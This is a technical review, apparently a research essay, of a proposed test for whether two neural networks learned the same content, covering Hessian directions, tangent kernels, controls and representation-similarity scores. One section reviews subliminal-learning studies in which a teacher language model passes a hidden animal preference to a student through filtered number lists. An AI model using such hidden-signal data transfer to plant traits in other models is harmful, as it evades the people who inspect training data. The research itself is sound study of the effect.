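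*TRAK* (2023), a method for estimating how each training example affects a network's outputs, is a partial precedent. It omits the p(1 − p) weights because they had little effect on its estimates, but it keeps the error, 1 − p, so hard examples still count for more. Like Wentworth's test, TRAK treats the network as linear in its parameters. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows that this approximation introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Its proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, which probably excludes the networks that Wentworth specified.

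Raising all ten class scores by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so cross-entropy has no curvature in that direction. Dropping the curvature leaves JᵀJ, which counts this direction like any other, so two networks could match on a direction that doesn't affect their predictions. Subtracting the mean of the ten scores from each score before computing J avoids this.

A simple check for any version is to recompute the steep directions without the hundred images that contribute most to them. If the directions change completely, a few images still dominate.

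## Whether a match shows more than equal behaviour

A reader objected under Wentworth's post in 2022 that a match between two networks with zero loss might be only a side effect of their giving the same answers on all their training data. The objection fails as stated, because two networks can compute exactly the same function and still not match. However, two networks can also match after learning unrelated things, so a match is evidence of shared learning only if it is stronger than the matches found in suitable controls. The worked examples below do not come from the post or its comments.

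### What the inference assumes

Suppose a tester carries a steep direction from network A to network B, and B moves along one of its own steep directions. To conclude that the networks share learned content, the tester has to assume that:

1. the agreement is closer than an arbitrary data change would give;
2. it requires more than equal outputs on the training data;
3. it results from training, and not just from the inputs or the architectures;
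4. a steep direction corresponds to something the network has learned and uses.

The reader disputed the assumption about equal outputs, but the other three turn out to be at least as doubtful.

### Networks that behave alike but do not match

The reader argued that if two networks behave almost identically and everything involved is smooth, their Hessians will be similar, so we would learn nothing new from finding that they are.

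But the Hessian also depends on how the network's outputs change as its parameters move away from their trained values. At a perfect fit with squared loss, it equals JᵀJ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Two networks can compute the same function but have quite different derivatives, so their Hessians can differ too.

Networks A and B have the same two training inputs, (2, 0) and (0, 1), with correct answers 2 and 1. A computes ax₁ + bx₂ and B computes ax₁ + b³x₂. With a = b = 1, both compute the same function, x₁ + x₂. The two formulas can also represent the same set of functions, because b³ can take any value. Yet the curvatures along a and b are 4 and 1 for A but 4 and 9 for B, so curvature is greatest along a in A and along b in B.

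We can run the test on A and B. Raising A's parameter a by 0.01 raises its first output by 0.02. The smallest data change that requires this step lowers both coordinates of the first input by 0.01. B computes the same function, so it needs the same correction, and its parameter a also rises by 0.01. This step is along the shallower of B's two directions, and its cosine with B's steepest direction is zero.

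B moves along one of its eigenvectors here, but with a different parameterisation it might not. Suppose B instead computes (c + d/2)x₁ + (c + 2d)x₂ with c = 1 and d = 0, which is again x₁ + x₂. Its curvature is then 9 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). The same data change moves it along (2, −1), which is neither eigenvector and has a cosine of 0.32 with the steepest direction. When a network has exactly as many parameters as outputs on the training data and J is invertible, a linear change of parameters can give it any positive definite tangent kernel without changing its function.

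The same thing can happen within one ordinary architecture, which wouldn't usually contain terms like b³. Suppose two networks both compute abx₁ + cdx₂. In the first, all four parameters equal 1, the nonzero curvatures are 8 and 2, and the steepest direction affects the first example. The second differs only in having c = 3 and d = ⅓. It computes the same function, but its curvatures are 8 and 9.1, and its steepest direction affects the second example. Training could well produce such a difference, because gradient descent with very small steps keeps c² − d² constant, so a network that starts with c much larger than d will tend to end that way.

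### Steepness depends on the parameterisation

These examples show a known problem. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the symmetries of deep networks, which Dinh and colleagues studied in 2017, may make the Hessian a poor guide to how well a network generalises. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) proves that moving far enough along a rescaling symmetry can make the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues arbitrarily large. For abx with input 1, the sum is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1), 4.25 at (2, ½) and about 16 at (4, ¼).

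One remedy is to measure curvature in a way that doesn't depend on the choice of parameters. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) does this by measuring it relative to the Fisher information matrix, which describes how fast the network's predicted probabilities change with its parameters. But this would leave Wentworth's test with nothing to compare. With squared loss, each output is usually treated as the mean of a normal distribution with a fixed variance, so the Fisher matrix is JᵀJ divided by that variance. At a perfect fit the Hessian is also JᵀJ, so the relative curvature is the same in every direction off the ridge.

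One argument for using the ordinary Hessian is that it governs how gradient descent moves. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* points out that this holds despite the Hessian's faults as a measure of generalisation. A steep direction therefore shows which output pattern a small parameter step can most easily change during training, but it does not establish which features the network uses.

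If we add to A a neuron that computes 10x₂ and give it an outgoing weight of zero, A's outputs stay exactly the same. But a small increase in that weight would change the second output a lot, so the curvature for that example jumps from 1 to 101, and the steepest direction lies almost entirely along the unused neuron's outgoing weight. This is fairly strong evidence against the assumption that steep directions correspond to what a network uses.

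*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) built networks of this kind on a larger scale. They trained eight networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, then altered them without changing the function, by adding unused neurons, duplicating neurons or rescaling them. When they added noise to the parameters, the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals, although the ones with duplicated neurons were less affected because the noise partly averaged out. Noise in the inputs did not produce this difference.

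For small noise, the expected rise in loss at a minimum is proportional to the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. A network that resists parameter noise therefore has little total curvature, and for such networks the reader's objection regains some force. Braun and colleagues proved that among two-layer linear networks that fit their data optimally, those least sensitive to parameter noise all have the same similarities between hidden activations. By their formulas, these networks also share the same W₂W₂ᵀ, where W₂ is the matrix of output weights. The tangent kernel of such a network depends only on these two quantities and the similarities between the inputs, so the training data determine the whole kernel.

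It follows that any two such networks have the same tangent kernel, even if one has more hidden neurons than the other. If their input gradients also agree, the networks must match perfectly. So equal behaviour alone doesn't guarantee a match, but equal behaviour plus a strong preference for low curvature can, at least in this simple family. Braun and colleagues suggest that methods such as penalising large weights may create this preference, but they show nothing as precise for deep nonlinear networks.

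### Internal differences the test would miss

Another commenter on the post doubted that methods like this can reveal much about what goes on inside a network. The commenter argued that the methods are too local, and that networks that are very different internally can behave the same on the data, so the methods cannot tell them apart.

The examples above show that this remark is too strong. The steep directions of abx₁ + cdx₂ change with the internal parameters, though the change is a rescaling that few people would call a difference in what the network has learned. The remark is right about parts of a network that do nothing on the training data. Suppose a neuron outputs zero for every training image and would still do so if the images or the parameters changed slightly. It then contributes nothing to J or to the input gradient G, so a tester could delete it, or replace it with a neuron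 that reacts to a different unseen pattern, without changing any score.

Other methods for comparing networks have a related limitation. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) calls two sets of activations functionally similar for a task if neither contains information about the correct answers that the other lacks. Activations that are similar for a detailed task are also similar for any task whose answers can be worked out from the detailed ones, but the reverse isn't guaranteed. Two networks whose activations are equally informative about which digit an image shows may contain different information about the slant or thickness of its strokes. Similarity covers all the information about the input only when the task is to reconstruct the input.

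Almudévar and Ortega conclude that similar representations are sufficient for functional similarity, which seems to conflict with Braun and colleagues' finding that identical hidden activations can support different functions. The conflict is mostly about definitions. Almudévar and Ortega ask what the best possible readout could extract from the activations, while Braun and colleagues look at what the network's actual output weights do with them. Wentworth's test is closer to Braun and colleagues' approach, because J depends on the weights that follow a layer as well as on its activations.

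### Networks that match without learning the same thing

Two models can also match despite having learned different things, which is a more serious problem for anyone who obtains a match. For example, suppose two linear models each compute w·x, where w is the list of weights. The derivative of the output with respect to the weights is the input x. J therefore contains only the training inputs, so two models trained on the same inputs have the same steep directions even if their labels differ.

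The inputs are again (2, 0) and (0, 1). Model A has the correct answers 2 and 1, so its weights are (1, 1). Model B has the correct answers 2 and −3, so its weights are (1, −3). For both, the steepest direction is the first weight. Lowering both coordinates of the first input by 0.01 lowers A's first output by 0.02, so A's first weight must rise by 0.01 to compensate. The same change raises B's first output by 0.02, so B's first weight must fall by 0.01. B's weights move exactly along its steepest direction, but the opposite way from A's, and the cosine is 1 if the sign is ignored, as it is in the usual score.

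This holds for any two linear models that fit their data exactly. If v is a steep direction of A and the tester uses the smallest data change, B's response is

dθ_B = (w_A·w_B / |w_A|²) v

B's response is always a multiple of v, so the match is perfect unless the two weight vectors are orthogonal, in which case B doesn't respond. With 784 pixels, two unrelated weight vectors of equal length are typically close to orthogonal, and the response would be about 1/28 as long as v. But the cosine doesn't depend on length, so it would still be 1. A tester should therefore report the sign and size of the response as well as its direction.

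Something similar probably happens in deep networks. In *Dissecting Hessian*, the copies of each classifier had nearly orthogonal weights, but their steep directions overlapped, mainly because of their average inputs. Across the layers studied, the main direction of a layer's inputs had an average squared cosine of 0.997 with the average input. The overlap also persisted among 16 networks trained with three combinations of learning rate, momentum and weight decay. The average input dominates throughout training, so *Dissecting Hessian* conjectures that the overlap is also present throughout.

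The ridge creates another kind of automatic agreement, because the pseudo-inverse removes the flat part of every response. Suppose B has a million parameters and ten outputs for each of 1,000 training images. At most 10,000 of its parameter directions are curved, and the rest are flat. A random parameter direction has, on average, at most 1 percent of its squared length in the curved directions, but B's response to any data change, even pure noise, lies entirely within them. B therefore moves along directions that matter for its loss whatever the data change, so only agreement on particular steep directions, or small groups of them, is informative.

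### Testing networks that make errors

The reader who raised the equal-behaviour objection also suggested avoiding it by comparing networks with nonzero loss, which almost all real networks have. Their outputs would differ and each would have discarded some information, so any similarity would exist despite different behaviour.

The suggestion has some merit. A network too small to fit all its data must fit some of it poorly, and it would be interesting if two architectures fit the same parts poorly. But the suggestion doesn't help with shared inputs, because a linear model's J contains only the inputs, however badly the model fits. It also brings back the error terms and, with cross-entropy, the hard images that dominated Wentworth's own trial.

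I think the best version of the test would use squared loss and networks slightly too small for their data. The tester would also have to check whether the two networks make the same errors, because if they do, their behaviour is equal again and the objection applies again.

### Controls

A single match score means little unless we know what score to expect from networks that share no learned content. The table lists useful control comparisons and what to conclude if a control scores as high as the real pair of networks.

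| Control | What an equally high score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Random data changes | Almost any data change produces this result |
| Untrained networks | The match comes from the inputs and architectures |
| Networks trained on shuffled labels | Training matters, but what the labels mean does not |
| Networks trained on different real labels for the same images | The networks share general image structure, not the task |
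| Networks that use different cues for the same labels | The score cannot separate different routes to the same answers |
| Repeated random seeds | Two architectures agree as well as two runs of one |

The formulas for zero loss can be applied even to an untrained network, which makes large errors, if the tester uses the network's own outputs as the correct answers. This makes the loss zero without changing J or G.

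Shuffled labels are a useful control because networks learn a lot from inputs alone. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained networks on photographs with entirely random labels and showed that the parameters still line up with the main directions of variation in the images. These networks then learned new image sets faster than networks that started from scratch, even after the researchers allowed for simple effects such as the size of the weights.

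The shuffled-label control may still be too weak. *Dissecting Hessian* found a clear gap between the outlying eigenvalues and the rest in untrained networks and in networks trained on true labels, but not in networks trained on random labels. Without a gap, the top directions are poorly defined, so a low score might result from the missing gap rather than from a difference in what the networks learned. A safer test would also include networks trained on two different real tasks, such as deciding whether a digit is odd and whether it is greater than four.

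Random data changes have a similar weakness. Independent noise in every pixel changes the outputs erratically from image to image, whereas a steep direction of a digit classifier probably changes the outputs for whole classes together. A match could score higher than the noise simply because both networks have learned to distinguish the ten classes. A stricter control would take the output change from one of A's steep directions and shuffle its values among images of the same digit before computing dx. This keeps the average change for each class but breaks the link between each value and its image. If the real data change scores no better than the shuffled one, the match may show only that the networks have both learned the labels.

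The control with different cues addresses the equal-behaviour objection most directly. Suppose every training image contains a digit whose colour also gives away the answer, and one network relies on shape and the other on colour. They give the same answers on all the training data for different reasons, so a good test should give them a low similarity score. Some existing methods, such as model stitching, fail to do this. Model stitching joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer, and counts the networks as similar if the combination works well. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) discusses earlier work that successfully stitched together networks trained to use different visual cues, and agrees that the high similarity is misleading. It recommends checking compatibility in both directions, which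 would also be sensible for Wentworth's test.

### How researchers have tested other similarity scores

Researchers have checked activation scores in this way, and the results suggest that an untested score deserves little trust. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, borrowed two criteria from statistics. A score should be sensitive to differences that affect what a network can do, and specific enough to ignore other differences.

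The three main scores tested were centred kernel alignment (CKA), PWCCA and the Procrustes distance. CKA compares which inputs have similar activations in each network. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced it in this form and reported that it could identify corresponding layers in networks with different seeds and widths where earlier scores failed. PWCCA finds the combinations of neurons in one layer that correlate best with combinations in the other. The Procrustes distance rotates one layer's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference.

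PWCCA failed a simple test of specificity when Ding and colleagues compared copies of the language model BERT trained from different random seeds. The PWCCA distance between the seventh layers of two copies was greater than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

CKA failed a sensitivity test by Ding and colleagues, who removed the smallest components of variation from BERT's last layer until each measure changed by more than it did between random seeds. For CKA, they had to remove 97 percent of the components. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the layer to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative had fallen from 80 to 63 percent, where guessing would give 50. The Procrustes distance crossed the threshold with about 85 percent of the components removed, and PWCCA with about 55 percent. Ding and colleagues attribute CKA's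 failure to its dependence on the largest components. A version of Wentworth's test that compares only the ten steepest directions could easily have the same fault.

They then quantified the tests by collecting many networks or layers, choosing the most accurate as a reference, and measuring how far each of the others differed from it in the score and in accuracy on some task. If the score is good, ranking the others by score difference should give the same order as ranking them by accuracy difference. The table gives some of the rank correlations, where 1 means identical order.

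| What varied | Task used to compare accuracy | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer of BERT | Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and removed components | Sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Seed for fine-tuning only | Sentences where word overlap misleads | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seeds for all of BERT's training | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Seeds for all of BERT's training | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
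| Seed of an image classifier | Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | not computed |

The row on misleading word overlap is the most relevant to the equal-behaviour objection. It covers 100 copies of BERT that performed similarly on ordinary test sentences but scored from 0 to nearly 60 percent on the misleading ones. Ding and colleagues computed the activations only on ordinary sentences, yet all three scores partly predicted these differences. The scores therefore reflected differences between the copies that their performance on ordinary sentences did not show.

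One could try Wentworth's test in the same way by training a hundred networks to zero loss on the same images, computing the match between each of them and a reference network, and checking whether a poor match predicts different answers on distorted or unfamiliar images. All the networks would agree on the training data, so that agreement could not explain a correlation. No score did well when the whole of training varied (the last three rows of the table), which suggests that success would be difficult.

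Ding and colleagues considered only a few kinds of networks and tasks, and proposed also varying the architecture and shuffling the labels. Klabunde and colleagues later listed 22 comparative tests of activation scores, including one with randomised labels. They found that most of these tests cover only a few scores and that no score does best overall. They also noted that disturbing the activations for a single input can strongly affect CKA, so sensitivity to a few examples is not unique to Wentworth's test.

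### Comparing networks from their weights alone

Equal behaviour on shared data would be less of a concern for a method that never runs the networks on data. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026) trained such a method, called PARIS, in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*. (This is not the Lin who studied tangent kernels.) PARIS represents all the computation leading up to a chosen layer as a graph, with the trained weights attached. Another neural network takes the graphs for two layers and predicts how similar their activations would be.

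PARIS accounts for some of the symmetries that make direct comparison of parameters useless. Reordering the neurons only relabels the graph, so it doesn't change the prediction. For transformers, the researchers multiply certain pairs of weight matrices together, which removes another arbitrary choice. They don't remove the effect of every change that preserves the network's function, because some of these changes alter the activations they want to compare. Rescaling that cancels out before the chosen layer leaves those activations unchanged, but it could still change PARIS's predictions. In tests on one family of image classifiers, the predictions stayed fairly stable under such rescaling.

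Lin and colleagues trained PARIS on image classifiers of different widths and depths and tested it on networks not used in training. In most settings, it predicted the rankings from five activation-based measures better than the eight alternatives they tried, especially in the version that processes both graphs together. It also helped choose which layers to stitch together, although its training included no stitching results. After the initial encoding, it compared a pair of layers about 37 times faster than the direct method.

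PARIS only partly avoids this objection, because it learns to reproduce activation scores measured on a fixed set of images. It therefore inherits any errors in those scores, including any failure to distinguish networks that use different cues. It also needs a collection of trained networks to learn from, whereas Wentworth's test needs only two networks and their data. Ding and colleagues' tests would apply equally well to both methods.

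## Whether a data change means the same thing to both networks

Wentworth's test computes a data change from network A's derivatives and then applies it to network B. This works only if B's outputs depend on the changed pixels in roughly the way A's do. A commenter on Wentworth's post expected the two to differ, because the computed change would leave the range of realistic images, where nothing in training makes two networks agree. Later experiments suggest that this problem is serious for arbitrary data changes and smaller for realistic ones, though a test limited to realistic changes may hardly need the data change.

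### The white-background objection

The commenter guessed that the steepest direction of an image classifier mainly controls the network's average output. If every training image has a white background, a network can set that average with its biases, or with any combination of background pixels, because those pixels never vary. Nothing makes two networks use the same combination, so a dx that works through A's combination would have no useful effect on B. The commenter thought networks trained to be very robust might be an exception.

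In the notation of the test, the objection is that the input gradients G_A and G_B differ. They only have to agree on the dx that the test uses. As a toy example that isn't from the comment, suppose 100 background pixels equal 1 in every training image. Two networks each multiply these pixels by 100 weights, and the products have to add up to 1. Gradient descent changes all 100 of a network's weights by the same amount, because the pixels they multiply are identical, so any differences between the random initial weights survive training.

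Let a and b be the trained background weights of A and B. The smallest pixel change that raises A's output by some amount is along a, and it raises B's output by a·b/|a|² times that amount. If the initial weights had a typical size of 0.1, this ratio averages about 0.01 and mostly lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If their typical size was 0.01, the ratio is about 0.5. If both networks started from the same random weights, it is exactly 1. Training added the same component to both networks' weights, so any difference between a and b is left over from their initial weights.

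MNIST's black backgrounds may be worse. If the software stores black as 0, training never changes the weights attached to a pixel that is black in every image. The smallest dx will still alter that pixel if those weights in A affect its output.

The test can still work when the ratio is low, provided it is the same for every image, because B's response then gets shorter but keeps its direction. The direction changes if the ratio varies between images, as it probably will in networks whose neurons are active for some images and not for others. For networks with one output, let m be the mean of the ratio over the images and s its standard deviation. If dx changes A's output by equally large amounts on all images, the cosine between the two networks' output changes is m/√(m² + s²). This is above 0.99 for m = 0.5 and s = 0.05, but only 0.10 for m = 0.01 and s = 0.1. In the second case the networks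 would look unrelated even if their tangent kernels were identical. A tester can check for this in advance, because computing the ratio for an image requires only one gradient from each network.

### Small changes with large effects

Koh and Liang showed that invisible changes to training images can flip a classifier's answers. In pixels, the changes moved the images by less than 1 percent of the average distance between a training image and its class average, but in the network's final features, they moved the images about as far as that average distance. They also pushed the images in a direction in which the training data vary little, which is where the commenter expected problems. But these attacks targeted a single network, so they don't show that other networks would ignore the changes.

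*Infusion* is a closer precedent for Wentworth's test. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used one classifier to compute small edits to training images, then trained a classifier of another architecture on the edited images. They found that the intended effect carried over only weakly, and better in one direction than in the other. Some asymmetry is expected, because the ratio a·b/|a|² changes when A and B swap places.

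### Subliminal learning

More evidence comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 and published in Nature in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard design:

1. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls, and ask it to continue short lists of numbers.
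2. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
3. They train a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

A student trained on numbers from a teacher that prefers owls often names the owl, and the effect can be large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats. The model chose cats in 3.1 percent of its answers before this training and 91.1 percent after it. When the numbers came from a teacher with no preference, it chose cats in 2.9 percent.

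Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer through numbers between different base models, meaning models with separate initial training. They attributed the transfer to shared initial parameters. Suppose the teacher has moved by Δ from the starting parameters θ₀. To first order, its outputs on the number prompts change by JΔ, where J is the parameter Jacobian on those prompts. If a student at θ₀ takes one small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, with squared loss and learning rate η, it moves by ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is η|JΔ|², which is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about.

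A student with different starting parameters has a different Jacobian, J′, so it moves by ηJ′ᵀJΔ, plus a step that corrects for the initial difference between the two models' outputs. This update is not guaranteed to bring the student closer to the teacher's trait.

Li and colleagues develop this argument with tangent kernels and test it on MNIST. Their network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs that play no part in the teacher's training. The student trains only on images of random noise, learning to copy just the teacher's extra outputs. A student that started from the teacher's initial parameters then classified 75.16 percent of the digits correctly, compared with only 9.52 percent for a student that started from different parameters.

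The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Copying the extra outputs leaves the weights that lead to the student's digit outputs at their random initial values. Without shared initial parameters, nothing links any of these outputs to a particular digit, so the expected accuracy is 10 percent no matter how much the student has learned about digits. Language models are a better test, because separately trained models already use the same words for the same animals.

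*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports another sign that arbitrary structure carries the trait. The transfer became substantially stronger when the researchers added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The leftover initial weights in the background example have the same effect, making two networks that share them respond alike to changes that barely affect other networks.

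### Transfer between different base models

The 2026 follow-ups found that transfer between different base models is possible but usually much weaker. Tang, Anand and Paulo made the most systematic comparison in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They used two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo, whose members differ in their initial parameters, training text or the order of that text. They counted the students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

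| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: initial parameters, not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, not initial parameters | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: everything | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: initial parameters, not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
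| OLMo: training text, not initial parameters | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| One model from each family | 14% | 2.5 |

All these counts were well above chance. The medians leave out the students that did not beat every control, so they overstate the typical effect. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models tended to come after long training that made the student somewhat worse at predicting text.

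Transfer therefore doesn't strictly require shared initial parameters, and sharing them is far from sufficient for full transfer. In Pythia, changing only the order of the training text cut the median rise from 35.3 to 6.0 points. In OLMo, sharing the text helped slightly more than sharing the initial parameters. Some of what the numbers carry seems to depend on what a model learned, not only on its initial parameters.

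Learned skills may transfer even less. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters wrote answers to ordinary instructions. Training on these answers raised one student's letter-counting accuracy from about 27 percent to as much as 59.8 percent. A student with a different base model reached only 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for its control. Direct training on letter counting raised that student's accuracy to 80.9 percent, so it was capable of learning the skill.

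Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the teacher's instruction acts much like a single steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Some of the vector's effects follow from its meaning, such as more talk of owls, while others are accidental and depend on the particular model. A list of numbers can transmit only the accidental effects. The researchers extracted vectors for ten traits from each of two models and tested whether they made the number lists easier to predict. Each model's vectors helped most reliably on its own lists, and one model's vectors made the other's lists harder to predict.

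A preference can pass between different models when the training signal includes meaning. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, including animal names, and the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. When they removed the animal names from the comparison, almost none of the preference passed from one Pythia model to a larger one.

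These experiments are only loosely comparable to Wentworth's test because they mostly change the answers a model has to give, and so depend more on the parameter Jacobian than on the input gradient. The amount of transfer also depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained copies of the teacher's own base model on 25,800 number lists. A student whose parameters could all change named the cat 3 percent of the time, while one restricted to a very small set of changes named it 87 percent. A weak effect on a second network could therefore come from how it was trained as well as from a difference in what the data mean to it.

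### Two generative networks that roughly agreed

Wentworth's second experiment, after the MNIST trial, gave a more hopeful result. He used two separately trained generative networks, which take a short list of numbers, the latent input, and produce an image. He found a latent input for each network so that both produced approximately the same image. He then computed the derivative of each image with respect to its latent input and took the singular value decomposition of each derivative.

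Large singular values correspond to the image's degrees of freedom, the ways a small change to the latent input can alter it. Singular values near zero correspond to changes the network cannot make from that point. The image directions of two networks can be compared because both networks' images consist of the same pixels, but their latent directions can't. Wentworth reported that roughly the same image directions were degrees of freedom in both networks.

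He also looked at separate patches of one image. Patches that were not next to each other depended strongly on the same few latent directions and were otherwise nearly independent, as a rough version of the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. He called all of this rough heuristic testing and published no numbers.

The agreement and the white-background objection concern different sets of changes, so the agreement doesn't refute the objection. A generative network trained on images with white backgrounds has to keep the background white, so its degrees of freedom will mostly be realistic changes, such as a thicker stroke. A classifier's input gradient covers every pixel, including those that never vary.

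Equal behaviour could also explain much of the agreement. If two networks can produce the same images near a given one, the possible small changes to that image are the same for both, however differently the networks work inside. Wentworth said that the experiment revealed little about the internals of networks. The experiment suggests that separately trained networks can treat the same changes as realistic, which would be useful for restricting dx.

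### Comparing input sensitivity directly

Several methods compare how networks respond to changes in their inputs without computing a parameter response. The method of Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, looks for the image changes on which a set of networks disagree most. Let d(u) be the size of the change in a layer's activations when the image moves a tiny distance along u. For two networks A and B and two image changes u and v, the disagreement is

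|log(d_A(u)/d_A(v)) − log(d_B(u)/d_B(v))|

If A is twice as sensitive to u as to v and B is half as sensitive, their log ratios differ by log 4, or about 1.39. The algorithm searches for the pair u and v that maximises this difference. With more than two networks, it maximises the variance of the log ratios instead.

Feather and colleagues applied this to layers of two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50. AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured parts of the image, and ResNet50 to changes in nearly uniform parts. This held across 100 test images and in three newly trained copies of each network, so the difference is a regular effect of architecture rather than an accident of one training run. Wentworth's test requires two different architectures, so a dx computed from ResNet50 might concentrate on plain backgrounds that AlexNet barely responds to.

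Training can matter more than architecture. Feather and colleagues added versions of both networks that had been trained on images altered to mislead them (adversarial training), and found the largest disagreement between the ordinary and the adversarially trained networks. Most layers of the ordinary networks were more sensitive to what looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained networks responded more to smooth patches of colour and to shading around edges. This supports the commenter's exception for robust networks, though it doesn't show that robust networks agree closely with each other.

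Principal distortions are specific to one image. In *Beyond Activation Alignment*, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026) instead average sensitivity over a whole dataset, considering only changes that the researcher chooses in advance. If the columns of P are the allowed directions and J_x contains the derivatives of a layer's activations with respect to the input, each network's summary is the average of (J_xP)ᵀ(J_xP) over the dataset. The score comparing two networks is 1 if their summaries are identical and falls towards 0 as their sensitivities diverge.

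To test the score, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani checked how often it could match each layer of a small image classifier with the same layer of a separately trained copy. The result depended on the family of changes:

| Allowed changes | Correct matches, 16 directions | Correct matches, 768 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 71.7% | 85.1% |
| Main directions in which the images vary | 77.5% | 93.8% |

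Linear CKA, which compares activations, reached 94.4 percent, so the sensitivity score is not a better way to match layers. But sensitivity to changes that resemble real variation identified the layers more reliably than sensitivity to arbitrary changes, as we would expect if the commenter's objection were right.

These methods measure which input changes a network responds to. A parameter response also depends on how the parameters can correct for the change, so it involves J as well as G. Two networks can match in one of these and differ in the other. Linear models with the same training inputs have the same J even if their weights, and therefore their input gradients, are unrelated. Conversely, two networks of the form abx₁ + cdx₂ with the same products ab and cd have the same input gradients, but their steep directions can differ if their individual parameters do. If Wentworth's test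 fails, comparing G_A dx directly with G_B dx would help to show whether the failure comes from the inputs or from the parameters.

### Restricting the data change to realistic images

The obvious remedy is to allow only changes that real images could undergo. In the test's algebra, this means choosing a matrix P of realistic directions for each image and finding the smallest z that satisfies

G_A P z = −J_A v

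The data change is then dx = Pz. If P contains the main directions in which the training images vary around their average, dx does not change constant background pixels, and the disagreement in the toy example disappears. P can also be the derivative of a generative network's output image with respect to its latent input. Wentworth's second experiment suggests that two such networks would give roughly the same P.

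Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, apply a similar restriction when comparing sensitivities. They treat realistic inputs as a curved surface and look only at how strongly each network stretches directions along it. At each point, they find the largest and smallest ratios of network A's stretch to network B's. They divide the smallest ratio by the largest and subtract the result from 1 to get the distance. If A stretches one direction twice as much as B does and the others equally, the distance is 0.5. This distance could distinguish networks whose features had changed a lot during training from networks whose features had barely changed, even though common activation scores rated the two kinds of network as highly similar.

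Results on subliminal learning also suggest that realistic data carry less of what is peculiar to one network. Li and colleagues varied the prompts given to a teacher model biased toward cats. The student chose cats in 90.8 percent of answers after training on random numbers, 63.1 percent after random gibberish and 34.3 percent after medical questions. In their MNIST experiment, noise images also transferred more than real digits did. Realistic inputs do not remove the problem, though, since an unbiased model chose cats in only 3.2 percent of answers.

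Restricting dx to realistic changes can leave the equation without an exact solution. With ten outputs, an exact solution exists for every v only if each image has at least ten realistic directions with independent effects on A's outputs. A good classifier is also fairly insensitive to many realistic changes, because a slightly slanted 7 is still a 7. If A's output is 100 times less sensitive to the best realistic change than to the best arbitrary one, dx has to be 100 times longer to have the same effect, and the first-order formulas may no longer hold.

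A deeper problem is that two networks may agree on realistic changes because they already behave the same way. If they give the same outputs on all realistic images, including those between the training examples, they must also have the same slopes along the directions that connect those images. G_A P and G_B P are then equal, and B's outputs change exactly as A's do. Real networks are trained on a limited number of images, so they would agree only approximately. But the more closely they agree, the less the data change adds to a direct comparison of the two tangent kernels.

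## Whether two networks rely on the same training examples

Two networks can respond quite differently to the same change in pixels. Leaving an image out of the training set is a simpler change. It is the same operation for every architecture, and its effects appear in the networks' outputs, which can also be compared. A second family of methods therefore varies which examples are in the training set and measures how a trained network's output on a test example changes.

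For each test example, this gives a list with one number per training example. If the training set has 50,000 images, the list has 50,000 entries, and the seventh entry always refers to the seventh image. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) point out in *Datamodels* that lists from different architectures can therefore be compared directly, without pairing neurons or parameters.

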